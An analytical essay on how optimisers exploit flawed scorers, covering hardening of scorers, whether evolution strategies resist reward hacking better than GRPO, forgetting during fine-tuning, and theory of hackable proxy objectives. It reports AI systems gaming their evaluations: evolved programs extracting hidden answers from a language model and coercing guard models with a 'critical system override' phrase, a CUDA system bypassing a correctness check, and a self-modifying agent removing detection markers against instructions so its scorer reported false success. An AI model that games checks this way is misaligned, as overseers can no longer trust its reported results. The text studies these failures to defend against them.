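Arithmetic doesn't help if the scorer tests the wrong cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a method that works on grids of every size, but chose to score it only on sizes that are perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for all the perfect squares and inconsistent for other sizes, a limitation they report. Someone who had seen only the score might have believed that the program solved the problem for every grid.

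A surprising score is a good reason to inspect the candidate, but the mistake may be in the expectation. One problem given to AlphaEvolve, about the roots of polynomials, asks which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true for every polynomial of a given kind. The team believed they already knew the complete answer and expected AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The search scored higher the more pairs it ruled out, and it scored lower than expected because it failed to rule out some pairs that the team had thought impossible. When they examined the polynomials, they found that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They conjectured two inequalities from the result, and another mathematician later proved both.

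### Candidates that interfere with the scorer

Some exploits change the scorer or extract information from it. Georgiev and colleagues built a game in which evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by sending simple questions to a cheap language model that knew the answer. They told the model never to reveal the function completely. The best programs worded a question about whether the function was periodic so that the model repeated the whole formula in its reply. The team then restricted the replies to yes or no and counted anything else as yes. This stopped the leaks, but the model still answered many of the harder questions wrongly.

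In a second game, language models played guards in a logic puzzle, and the score was the average prize money won. The right questions guarantee $110, but a logically perfect strategy averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood complicated questions. Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. Later programs reached the full $110 by telling the guards that a "critical system override" required them to tell the truth. The score measured both how well a program solved the puzzle and how well it could control the guards.

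The Tokyo company Sakana AI has acknowledged two cases in its own work. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves small programs for graphics processors and scores them on speed once they pass a correctness test. After outside users questioned the reported speeds, Sakana AI said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness test. The company strengthened the scorer and began revising its results.

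The other case involved the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from Sakana AI and academic partners in which coding agents modify their own code. One experiment was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The scorer detected these claims using special markers in the agents' output. One agent's modified code removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the scorer reported success although the problem remained. As with the deleted files, the candidate could alter the evidence the scorer relied on.

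### Making a written scorer harder to exploit

The first step is to check the whole specification, including the parts that seem too obvious to mention. The transaction scorer also needed to test that each of the 100 original transactions appears exactly once. The scorer should take the list of transactions from the original workload and the prices from the original network, never from the candidate. Before starting a search, users can also submit deliberately useless candidates, such as an empty list, a single transaction or a van that stays in the yard. If any of them scores well, a few minutes of testing has found a gap in the specification that could have wasted a whole run.

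The penalty for missing outputs must be larger than what the omission saves. In the courier example, dropping three parcels saves 11 litres, so plan C still beats plan B if the penalty is 3 litres per parcel but loses if it is 4. The simplest solution is to reject every incomplete plan. A graded penalty gives the search more guidance, and the scorer for the Olympiad tiling problem shows how to make one safe. The goal there is to use as few tiles as possible while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The scorer adds one point for each tile and one for each uncovered square too many or too few in a row or column, and the lowest total wins. Removing a tile of a by b squares from a valid tiling saves one point but adds 2ab, because each extra uncovered square counts in both its row and its column. The added penalty is at least 2, even for the smallest tile, so removing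 a tile always raises the total. Overlapping tiles get an infinite penalty.

Exact arithmetic is worth the extra computation, at least for the candidates that matter. If it is too slow to run on every candidate, the search can use a fast scorer for most of them and apply the exact one before accepting a new incumbent. The audit of the scheduling runs limited computation in a similar way by re-executing only six programs per run. Applying the exact scorer during the search is better than waiting until the end, because by then copies of an exploit may have replaced the programs that don't use it. Oved and colleagues suggest recording one coverage number for every candidate during the run, which would have made their re-executions unnecessary.

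Isolation means a candidate can return an output but affect nothing else. Each candidate should run in a separate process that can't read or change the reference answers, the scoring code, the logs or other candidates' files. The scorer should count a crash, a missing file or an impossible number as a failure. It should limit elapsed time as well as processor time. In one GenProg experiment, the scorer limited only processor time, and the system produced programs that slept forever and so never reached the limit.

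None of these measures supplies a requirement that nobody has thought of. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search that designed a lens system which met every formal specification and performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier method, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Any optical engineer would have rejected it, but the specifications didn't include a maximum thickness.

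## Whether evolving weights exploits a score less than reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with GRPO using a scorer that rewarded short answers, whether or not they were right. They concluded that the evolution strategy was less prone to exploiting the scorer. In the current version of their paper, revised in February 2026, they make the broader claim that evolution strategies are "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than gradient-based methods. They also expect models tuned this way to be less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails.

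If evolving weights does exploit a score less than reinforcement learning, people could protect themselves from a flawed scorer by changing the optimiser, without finding the flaw. But the evidence cited for this comes from one small experiment, and later work shows that evolution strategies also change behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

### Rewarding short answers

Qiu and colleagues tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with seven billion parameters, to answer questions concisely. The score depended on how concise the answers were, not on whether they were correct. They ran each setting four times, with 1,000 updates per run, and the comparison includes only settings with an average score above 0.85. The GRPO settings differ in β, the weight of a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The evolution strategy had no such penalty. The ± figures are standard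 deviations.

| Method and setting | Score | KL divergence | Nonsense symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | not seen |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | not seen |
| ES, σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | not seen |
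| ES, σ = 0.0015, α = 0.00075 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | not seen |

The exploit was to answer with a few nonsense symbols instead of words. GRPO sometimes produced such answers when the KL penalty was absent or very small, but not when the penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.0167 or more. The evolution strategy reached similar or higher scores without the exploit, so poor optimisation doesn't explain why the exploit didn't appear. The strategy's practical advantage here is that it needed no search for a good β, which Qiu and colleagues expect to vary from problem to problem.

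The experiment is small, with eight runs in total across the table's two evolution-strategy settings. If the true rate of exploitation were 31%, all eight runs would still show no exploitation 5% of the time. Qiu and colleagues report similar conclusions from further runs with other values of α and β, but these use the same task.

The table also has no column for accuracy. Short wrong answers in ordinary words exploit the same scorer as nonsense symbols, but are harder to spot. Without a measurement of G, a model that answers "Paris" to every question about capitals would look like a success.

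The table's caption contradicts itself, which makes the GRPO results harder to interpret. It marks the settings in which Qiu and colleagues saw exploitation, but according to the same caption, the results include only models that did not exploit the score. Both the first and current versions of the paper contain this contradiction. Perhaps they dropped the exploiting runs from the averages for the marked settings. Those averages would then come from fewer than four runs and might understate how far GRPO moved the model. This would explain why GRPO with no KL penalty has the lowest KL divergence of the four GRPO settings, although the paper describes "excessive divergence" without the penalty. The table doesn't show how many runs exploited the score.

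Qiu and colleagues also report that GRPO's scores varied 15.5 times as much between runs as the evolution strategy's. This figure compares the most variable GRPO setting with the steadiest evolution-strategy setting. Comparing the steadiest GRPO setting with the more variable evolution-strategy setting gives a ratio of about 4.8, so the evolution strategy was more consistent in both comparisons.

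### Where the randomness enters

One of the explanations Qiu and colleagues offer is that the methods explore differently. GRPO samples each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. Suppose a nonsense symbol has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at each position in a 100-token answer. About 1% of answers will contain it. With 200 questions and eight answers to each, that is about 16 answers in every pass through the data. If one of them outscores the other seven answers to the same question, GRPO directly raises the probability of its tokens, including the symbol, so the symbol appears more often in the next pass.

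An evolution strategy adds randomness to the weights. If each copy always chooses its most probable token, it will produce a rare token only if the noise makes that token the most probable.

Suppose that happens, and one copy out of 30 gets an enormous score. Its weight is about 5.4, as in the earlier example with 30 candidates, so it contributes α × 5.4/30 times its noise vector to the update. In these runs α is half of σ, so the model moves about 9% of the way towards the exploiting copy. If the exploit doesn't work at that point, the next generation starts from a model without it, and the search would have to find it again by chance, because the new noise vectors will be almost at right angles to the old one.

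Evolution strategies can still learn exploits that raise the score gradually. If each word left out of an answer raises the score slightly, the copies that leave out a word or two will outscore the others in every generation, and the updates will keep shortening the answers long after they have stopped being useful.

A varied population doesn't protect against exploits by itself. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* proves that if every member of a population answers once, the population is at least as likely to produce a correct answer when its members' success rates differ as when they all succeed at the average rate. The same proof applies to exploits. If one of 30 copies always exploits the score and the others never do, the population is certain to produce an exploit. If each copy exploits it with probability 1/30, the chance is 64%. So an evolution strategy may be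 more likely to find an exploit than a uniform population, and any protection has to come from the averaging that follows.

### Averaging over a cloud of models

The other explanation builds on *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, which Joel Lehman, Jay Chen, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley published in 2018. A finite-difference method estimates the slope at a point by taking tiny steps away from it. An evolution strategy with a tiny σ does much the same, but one with a larger σ optimises J, the average score of many models with nearby weights, so it favours weights whose neighbours also score well. Qiu and colleagues argue that an exploit is usually an isolated solution whose neighbours score poorly, which would put it at a disadvantage.

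We can test this argument on a score with two peaks that are far apart. Each has the shape of a bell curve with height h and width w, where the width is the standard deviation. Averaging over a cloud with noise scale σ changes the height to

h × w / √(w² + σ²)

The honest peak has a height of 1 and a width of 2. The exploit has a height of 5, and the table lists two possible widths for it.

| σ | Honest peak | Exploit, width 0.1 | Exploit, width 2 |
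|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no averaging) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.54 | 4.99 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 4.47 |

The argument works against the narrow exploit once σ passes about 0.51, when the honest peak becomes the higher one. It fails completely against the wide exploit, because averaging lowers both peaks by the same proportion and the exploit stays five times as high. A much narrower exploit can also stay above the honest peak: with σ = 1, a width of 0.19 is enough, which is less than a tenth of the honest peak's width.

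Averaging also makes a narrow exploit easier to find. The exploit's raw score is practically zero one unit from its centre, so a search there would get no signal from it. With σ = 1, the average score at that point is 0.30 and rises towards the exploit. Averaging could therefore lead a search to the exploit if the search starts near it and far from the honest peak.

On the other hand, adding dimensions strengthens the case for averaging. Suppose the exploit has a width of 1 and σ is also 1. In one dimension, the exploit is still higher than the honest peak after averaging, at 3.54 compared with 0.89. But each further direction in which the score varies multiplies the exploit's height by 0.71 and the honest peak's by 0.89. With seven directions in total, the honest peak is higher. A language model may have many more than seven, so even a moderate difference in width could matter.

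The answer then depends on how wide the exploits are, and the errors in earlier examples were often wide. The courier firm can leave three of its 40 parcels behind in 9,880 ways, and the score doesn't count the loss in any of them. The straight line fitted to the van's speeds is an even wider error, because averaging a straight line over a symmetric cloud gives back the same line, so the van would slow down at any σ. Nonsense symbols may be a narrow exploit in the space of weights, but Qiu and colleagues don't report measuring this. They also write that there is still no direct evidence for their related idea that noise in the weights smooths a jagged score.

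Dailey and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They moved a model's weights along a random direction and measured its Sudoku accuracy at many points. Much of the variation was on a far smaller scale than the noise used in training, so averaging over perturbed copies does smooth out small bumps. They also generated 300 perturbed copies at each of several noise levels. Late in training, copies at the usual σ scored several standard deviations below the unperturbed model, which is the one people use afterwards. An evolution strategy can therefore find a model whose neighbours score well on average, while the model itself scores much higher than they do.

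Raising σ to average out more exploits has a cost. In their simplified model, the σ that gives the fastest progress satisfies

σ⁴ = 2s² / (the sum of the squared curvatures)

where s is the standard deviation of the random variation in the score, and the curvatures describe how sharply the score bends in each direction. The width of an exploit doesn't appear in the formula. If a team reduces s to a quarter by scoring each copy on more questions, the best σ is halved, and the averaging then removes fewer exploits. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* likewise warns that a small σ can lead to overfitting the observed scores, while a large one can make performance collapse.

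Researchers could check the explanation directly by running the same noise test on the GRPO models that answer in symbols. They would add increasing amounts of noise and see whether the exploit disappears at a lower level than genuine short answers do. If the exploit persists at σ = 0.001, noise in the weights can't explain why the evolution strategy didn't learn it.

### Behaviour that the score leaves out

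Even without an exploit, training that raises the score can hurt G by damaging abilities that the score doesn't measure. Averaging over a cloud doesn't prevent this, because J includes only the score.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, looked for such side effects. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, on four tasks in turn: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry, and yes-or-no questions about a text. The evolution strategy had 100 updates per task. After each task, they also tested the model on two benchmarks outside the training: MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as length limits.

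| After training on | MMLU, ES (%) | MMLU, GRPO (%) | IFEval, ES (%) | IFEval, GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the fall is about ten times the standard error of a single score. IFEval has only 541 prompts and a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the differences there are too small to interpret. The experiment used one model and one random seed, so another run might give a different result.

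Some side effects were good, such as a rise in chemistry accuracy from 63% to about 69% under the evolution strategy before chemistry training began. But with 300 updates per task instead of 100, the model scored higher on each task when trained on it alone, and lost much more of its performance on earlier tasks when Hoy and colleagues trained it on them in sequence. If the team wants all four abilities, the longer runs raise the score on the current task at the expense of G.

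They also measured KL divergence separately for each task. On Countdown, the first task, the evolution strategy changed the model's outputs slightly less than GRPO did (0.23 against 0.29), in line with the low values Qiu and colleagues found. On other tasks, it changed them more than GRPO did. Training on mathematics changed the outputs on yes-or-no questions by 0.23 with the evolution strategy and by 0.01 with GRPO. A low KL divergence on the training task therefore doesn't show that the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same.

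### How far the weights drift

In these runs, the evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 times as far as GRPO. The distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and tuned weights, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The update rule explains why it is so large. Suppose the score is flat, so that the standardised scores Zᵢ are unrelated to the noise:

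1. For any one weight, Zᵢεᵢ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Averaging over N candidates divides the variance by N, and multiplying by α multiplies it by α². One update therefore adds a variance of α²/N.
3. Each update uses fresh noise, so the variances add up. After T updates the total is α²T/N.
4. Summing over all d weights gives an expected squared distance of α²Td/N.

With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4.02 billion and N = 30, the squared distance is about 7,540, and its square root is 86.8. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3, and the formula continues to fit after the others:

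| Updates so far | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | Measured GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The formula doesn't depend on the tasks or the scorer. Nearly all the movement is a random walk whose length depends on the settings and model size, and it would be about as long if the scorer returned random numbers. A single noise vector with σ = 0.0015 has a length of about 95, so after 100 updates the model is almost as far from its starting point as a perturbed copy is from its parent.

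Such a long distance needn't mean an equally large change in behaviour. When Hoy and colleagues moved the original model in the direction of the evolution strategy's update, its performance on the outside benchmarks fell about as much as it did in a random direction. Moving it the same distance in GRPO's direction did more harm, but GRPO itself moves the model only about a hundredth as far as the evolution strategy does.

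The distance also doesn't predict the damage at each stage. All four tasks added roughly the same squared distance, but MMLU fell by 0.5, 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8 points. Either the damage depends on what the model is learning as well as on the drift, or early drift does less damage than later drift.

### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reported larger losses within a single run in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. "Catastrophic forgetting" means that a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown problems and tested it throughout on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates. Further training hardly improved it, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling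 and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

This is misoptimisation without an exploit, because every Countdown answer scored as correct was correct. A team that watched only the Countdown score would have seen a plateau that looked harmless.

Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to how far the weights moved and how many of them changed. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. It had changed most of the weights, while GRPO had left about 95% of them nearly unchanged. This explanation is consistent with the random walk, but the experiment shows only that drift and forgetting increased together. They acknowledge that one old task can't represent everything a model might forget.

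*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) disputes how far this result generalises. Its four models drifted 41 to 44 times as far under the evolution strategy as under GRPO, but mostly kept their abilities. The next table covers the three models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It shows the average change, in percentage points, on five tests they were not trained on: commonsense questions, multi-step reading questions, Countdown, difficult science questions and short programs. "One answer" is the chance that a single answer is correct, and "best of 32" is the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct.

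| Model | One answer, ES | One answer, GRPO | Best of 32, ES | Best of 32, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

None of these figures looks like catastrophic forgetting. The paper concludes that the evolution strategy preserved abilities outside the training task better than GRPO, which is true if the model gives 32 answers and someone can pick out the right one. For a user who reads only one answer, GRPO did better with all three models. The two measures give different results because GRPO makes a model's answers more alike. The model gets more of them right on average but becomes less likely to solve a hard problem in at least one of many attempts.

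The paper also suggests why large drift can be fairly harmless. It took the trained models and restored the original value of every weight that had changed by 0.0015 or less. This undid between 78% and 93% of the changes, but accuracy on the trained task stayed roughly the same, so most of the drift had contributed little to the gain in the score. Some of the largest changes were in the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the model, and the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text.

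The paper attributes the losses that Abdi and colleagues found to overfitting on a small training set. This is plausible with only 200 problems and hundreds of updates. But overfitting would normally also lower accuracy on new Countdown problems, and Countdown accuracy levelled off and stayed high. The paper also used different outside tests, so it doesn't show that HellaSwag or MMLU scores would not have fallen.

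The three sets of results may be compatible. After the first of Hoy and colleagues' four tasks, models trained with either method scored 77.0% on MMLU. Their scores diverged during the later tasks, as the drift accumulated. A single training run on a varied set of problems may do little harm, while a long run on 200 problems, or several runs in a row, may do a lot. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* raises the concern that evolution strategies may preserve abilities less reliably when people keep retraining a model.

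### A comparison that would settle the claim

Both methods would have to optimise the same imperfect scorer on several tasks, with G measured separately. One way to do this is to train on questions with known answers, using a scorer that ignores correctness, as the conciseness scorer does, and record accuracy throughout. Another is to use a gold model as a stand-in for G, as Gao and colleagues did.

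A fair test should compare models with the same score, not the same number of updates, because a weak optimiser exploits a scorer less simply by raising the score less. It isn't clear whether GRPO or the evolution strategy is the weaker optimiser. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, by 22 points in one of them, while Hoy and colleagues found the evolution strategy ahead on all four tasks when it had 300 updates. Qiu and colleagues compared models with similar scores, and a larger study should do the same. It should also tune GRPO's KL penalty as carefully as the evolution strategy's σ.

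A study also needs about 20 runs of each method to distinguish reliably between one that exploits the scorer in half its runs and one that does so in a tenth of them.

The tasks should include both narrow and wide exploits. For example, one scorer might give full marks to a particular meaningless string, and another to any answer under five words. If averaging over a cloud of weights is what protects the evolution strategy, it should keep a higher G than GRPO on the narrow exploit and lose most of that advantage on the wide one. The results should also report tests of unrelated abilities separately, since a method could avoid every exploit and still make the model lose general knowledge.

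## What scores can reveal about the intended objective

A black-box search collects information only about the score, M. Drawing conclusions from it about the intended objective, G, requires assumptions about how M and G are related, which people have to supply.

Thirty candidates can be ranked in 30! orders, so ranking one generation yields at most log₂(30!), or about 108, bits of information. Comparing an offspring with its parent in a (1+1) loop yields at most one bit. A thousand generations of 30 could therefore yield up to 108,000 bits, but all of that information would be about the proxy score M.

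Once M is fixed, the scores it returns don't depend on G:

P(scores | M, G) = P(scores | M)

If the courier firm already knows exactly what its scorer computes, it learns nothing about G from even a very long list of scores. If the scorer is a trained model that nobody fully understands, people can learn more about M from the list, but they learn about G only as far as they have reason to think that M follows G.

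### Two goals that fit the same record

Suppose an engineer takes over the courier firm's optimiser and thinks the managers are equally likely to want "least fuel" or "least fuel with every parcel delivered". The fuel rule gives a plan the same score whichever goal the managers have, so each new score leaves the odds at 50:50.

Asking the managers to rank the plans wouldn't help either if every plan delivers all 40 parcels, because such plans rank in the same order under both goals. For example, plan B ranks above plan A under both.

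The engineer learns much more by asking whether the managers would prefer plan C, which leaves three farms without their parcels, to plan B. If their answer is 95% reliable, a "no" is 19 times as likely when the parcels matter as when they don't, so the odds that they matter move to 95:5. The answer gives about 0.71 bits of information about G, less than a hundredth of what a ranking of 30 candidates can give about M.

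The total uncertainty about G may not be large. If the engineer lists 20 possible requirements, each as likely to matter as not, the uncertainty is 20 bits. Finding out which ones matter would take at least 28 answers of the same reliability, which a manager could give in an afternoon.

### Scores that never mislead a search

One way around the problem would be a score that is simpler than G but still safe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined when such a score can exist. They call M and G hackable on a set of candidates if the set contains two candidates that M and G rank in opposite orders, not counting ties. The fuel score and the managers' goal are unhackable on plans A and B, but adding plan C makes them hackable.

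Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. G gives one point for each clean room. If M counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two of the eight possible sets of clean rooms in the opposite order to G. If M counts only the attic, a clean attic alone scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, although G gives the second option twice as many points.

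Even the better of these scores fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of days, averages 0.5 on both M and G. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, has an M of 0 and a G of 1, so M ranks it below the first robot even though its G is higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. Their result requires finite numbers of situations and actions. The set of policies must also contain an open set, which roughly means that one can change the probabilities slightly in any direction without leaving the set. M and G are then unhackable only if they rank the policies in the set in the same order or one of them is constant. This is because M and G are both weighted sums of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so unless they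 increase fastest in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for M are considered, because that set also contains an open set.

With a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any G there is a non-constant M that ranks some policies differently from G but never reverses G's order for any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their theorem: the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one straight line. Along a line, every non-constant score of this kind rises steadily in one direction, so one that doesn't rank the policies as G does must rank them in reverse.

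The 2026 paper also extends the analysis to scorers that use the right goal in a flawed simulation. Some contradiction is again almost unavoidable on large sets of policies. On finite sets, however, the conditions that guarantee a harmless simplified score don't guarantee a harmless simplified simulator. This matters for the courier firm because its score comes from a simulator, so both the goal and the simulation could be wrong.

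The theorem about finite sets applies to program evolution, since there are only finitely many programs of a given maximum length. It also covers models that always choose their most probable next word, if their texts have a maximum length. A safe M that is simpler than G may therefore exist. The proof constructs such an M by adjusting G until some preference becomes a tie, so people who can't write G down can't use this construction. The search can't identify a safe M either, because a safe score and an unsafe one can return the same numbers for every candidate tried so far.

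Optimising a hackable score doesn't always cause damage. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since it counts pairs of policies that a search would almost never encounter. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often damage occurs in small simulated environments. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as G, blended the two to make proxies, and optimised each proxy increasingly hard. G rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, although nearly all the proxies were hackable because they ranked some policies differently from G. Real scorers aren't random blends, so the 19.3% doesn't estimate how often optimising them causes damage.

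*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition, in which M must correlate with G on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising M lowers G below the base policy's level. Suppose the courier firm's base is plan A, with a G of 40, and the search moves from plan B, with a G of 48, to a plan with an M of 55 and a G of 44. Skalse and colleagues would call the score hackable because G fell. Under the looser definition, no hacking has occurred because G is still higher than it was under plan A, before the search. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the reward function it repairs is not hackable in this looser sense. The guarantee depends on the feedback, which supplies information missing from the original score.

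### What people do and what they want

Besides the scores, the firm has years of records of the routes that its dispatchers chose, but these records alone can't determine G. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's goal, even if an observer knows exactly what that person would do in every situation.

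A person can be modelled as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

The dispatchers drive plan A, although plan B would use 8 litres less. Each row below explains their behaviour perfectly:

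| What they want | How they plan |
|---|---|
| To save fuel and deliver every parcel | Well, but with mistakes in the order of the stops |
| To drive exactly the routes they drive | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly those routes | By always choosing what they want least |
| Nothing | By habit |

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The last three explanations need only a description of the behaviour and a few short instructions, so their programs are close to the shortest possible. The sensible explanation also has to specify which mistakes the dispatchers make and how large they are. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish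 a goal from its opposite.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give any explanation a short code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, pointing to the many detailed and inconsistent judgements people make about rationality. They don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want from shared assumptions about which goals are plausible and which choices are mistakes. Those assumptions can't be learned from behaviour alone, so somebody has to build them in.

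A search that sees only scores has even less evidence about the intended objective, G, than an observer of behaviour. Writing a scorer is also behaviour, because somebody chose to write it that way, so inferring G from a written scorer requires an assumption about how people write scores. Anyone who trains a scorer on the plans that dispatchers accepted makes a similar assumption, usually that the dispatchers chose well.

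### Reading a written score as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose such an assumption: people tend to write scores that lead to good results in the settings they have in mind. If E is that setting, the probability that an author with the goal G writes the score M is

P(M | G, E) ∝ exp(β × V(M, G, E))

Here V is the average G of what an optimiser would produce in E if it were given M, and β is how good the author is at writing scores. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

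P(G | M, E) ∝ P(G) × exp(β × V(M, G, E)) / Z(G)

Z(G) is the sum of the same exponential over every score the author could have written. Without it, a goal that gives high values to everything would look probable for that reason alone.

Suppose the author of the courier score imagined only plan B, which takes 8 hours, and an express plan that takes 6 hours and uses 70 litres. Both deliver everything. The author could have scored fuel alone, fuel with 20 points off for each undelivered parcel, or time at 10 points off per hour, and in fact scored fuel alone. With β = 0.1, equal prior probabilities, and an optimiser that always finds the best plan:

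| Possible goal | G of plan B | G of express plan | Chance of writing the fuel score | Probability of this goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel only | 48 | 30 | 46% | 45% |
| Fuel and parcels | 48 | 30 | 46% | 45% |
| Time | 20 | 40 | 11% | 10% |

The fuel score is evidence that the firm cares more about fuel than time, but not that it is indifferent to parcels, because adding a delivery penalty would have changed nothing in the setting the author imagined.

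Now the search proposes plan C, which is worth 59 under one of the two most likely goals and −1 under the other. Plan B is worth 48 under both. A cautious search that ranks plans by their worst plausible value keeps plan B. Plan B also has the higher simple average across the two goals, 48 compared with 29.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava, but writes the score for a map without lava. On a new map with lava, a robot that maximises the score drives straight through it, while a robot that uses inverse reward design goes around it. In another test, two sensors that always agreed on the original map disagree on the new one. The score-maximising robot heads for places that only one sensor identifies as the target, while the robot using inverse reward design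 goes to the target on which both agree.

Calculating Z(G) exactly takes a lot of computation because it means solving an optimisation problem for every score the author might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations, one of which treats the score as if the author had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times. A method that avoids anything the author hadn't imagined might also reject real improvements, such as a proposal from the courier firm's search to leave parcels in secure lockers.

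The set of possible goals must also include the right one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this set can differ from the set of scores that the score's author could have written, so it may include requirements that never appeared in any score. But if nobody includes undelivered parcels among the possible requirements, and the data contain no trace of them, no calculation will give them any weight. The method also needs a description of the settings the score's author had in mind. A black-box optimiser doesn't have this description, so the people running the search would have to apply the method outside the optimiser.

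### Choosing which question to ask

Inverse reward design can also show where more information is needed. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that infer a range of possible goals and then ask the user about the situations where the systems are most uncertain.

The same approach works with any set of plausible scorers. The search looks for two candidates that the scorers rank differently, and a person is asked which is better. Asking about plans A and B would not help distinguish the two goals that the engineer considered, because both rank B higher. If the person's answers are 95% reliable, a question yields 0.71 bits of information when the two predicted answers are equally probable, but only 0.30 bits when one of them already has 90% of the probability.

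The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. Two scorers might disagree sharply about a plan that needs three vans, but finding out which is right wouldn't help a firm that owns one. Disagreement about the incumbent plan matters much more, because the firm is about to use that plan.

Asking about disagreement between scorers provides new information about G, which penalising it does not. But asking can still miss blind spots that all the scorers share. If every scorer ignores undelivered parcels, their scores give no reason to ask about plan C.

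### People who rank the search's own candidates

In interactive evolution, people rank the candidates in each generation instead of a separate scorer. Evolution strategies suit this well, since several use only ranks. Ye studies optimisers that use a ranking oracle, which orders candidates without giving them values, and presents human preferences as an important application.

Human ranking is slow. A full ranking of 30 candidates conveys up to 108 bits, so a person comparing two at a time needs at least 108 comparisons in the worst case, even with the best procedure. At ten seconds each, that takes 18 minutes per generation. Ye's method needs less information because the order within the best and worst quarters doesn't matter. With 32 candidates, a person could put the best eight in one pile and the worst eight in another without ordering either pile, which conveys at most 43 bits. Ye notes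 that it is still unclear how much more efficient a search is with full rankings than with simple comparisons.

Ye's proofs allow for noise in the rankings only if it averages out. People also make errors that don't average out, such as overlooking plan C's three missing farms every time they see its map. Their ranking is then another proxy score, and the search will raise it even when that lowers G. Showing them the number of undelivered parcels would help more than asking them to look at the map again.

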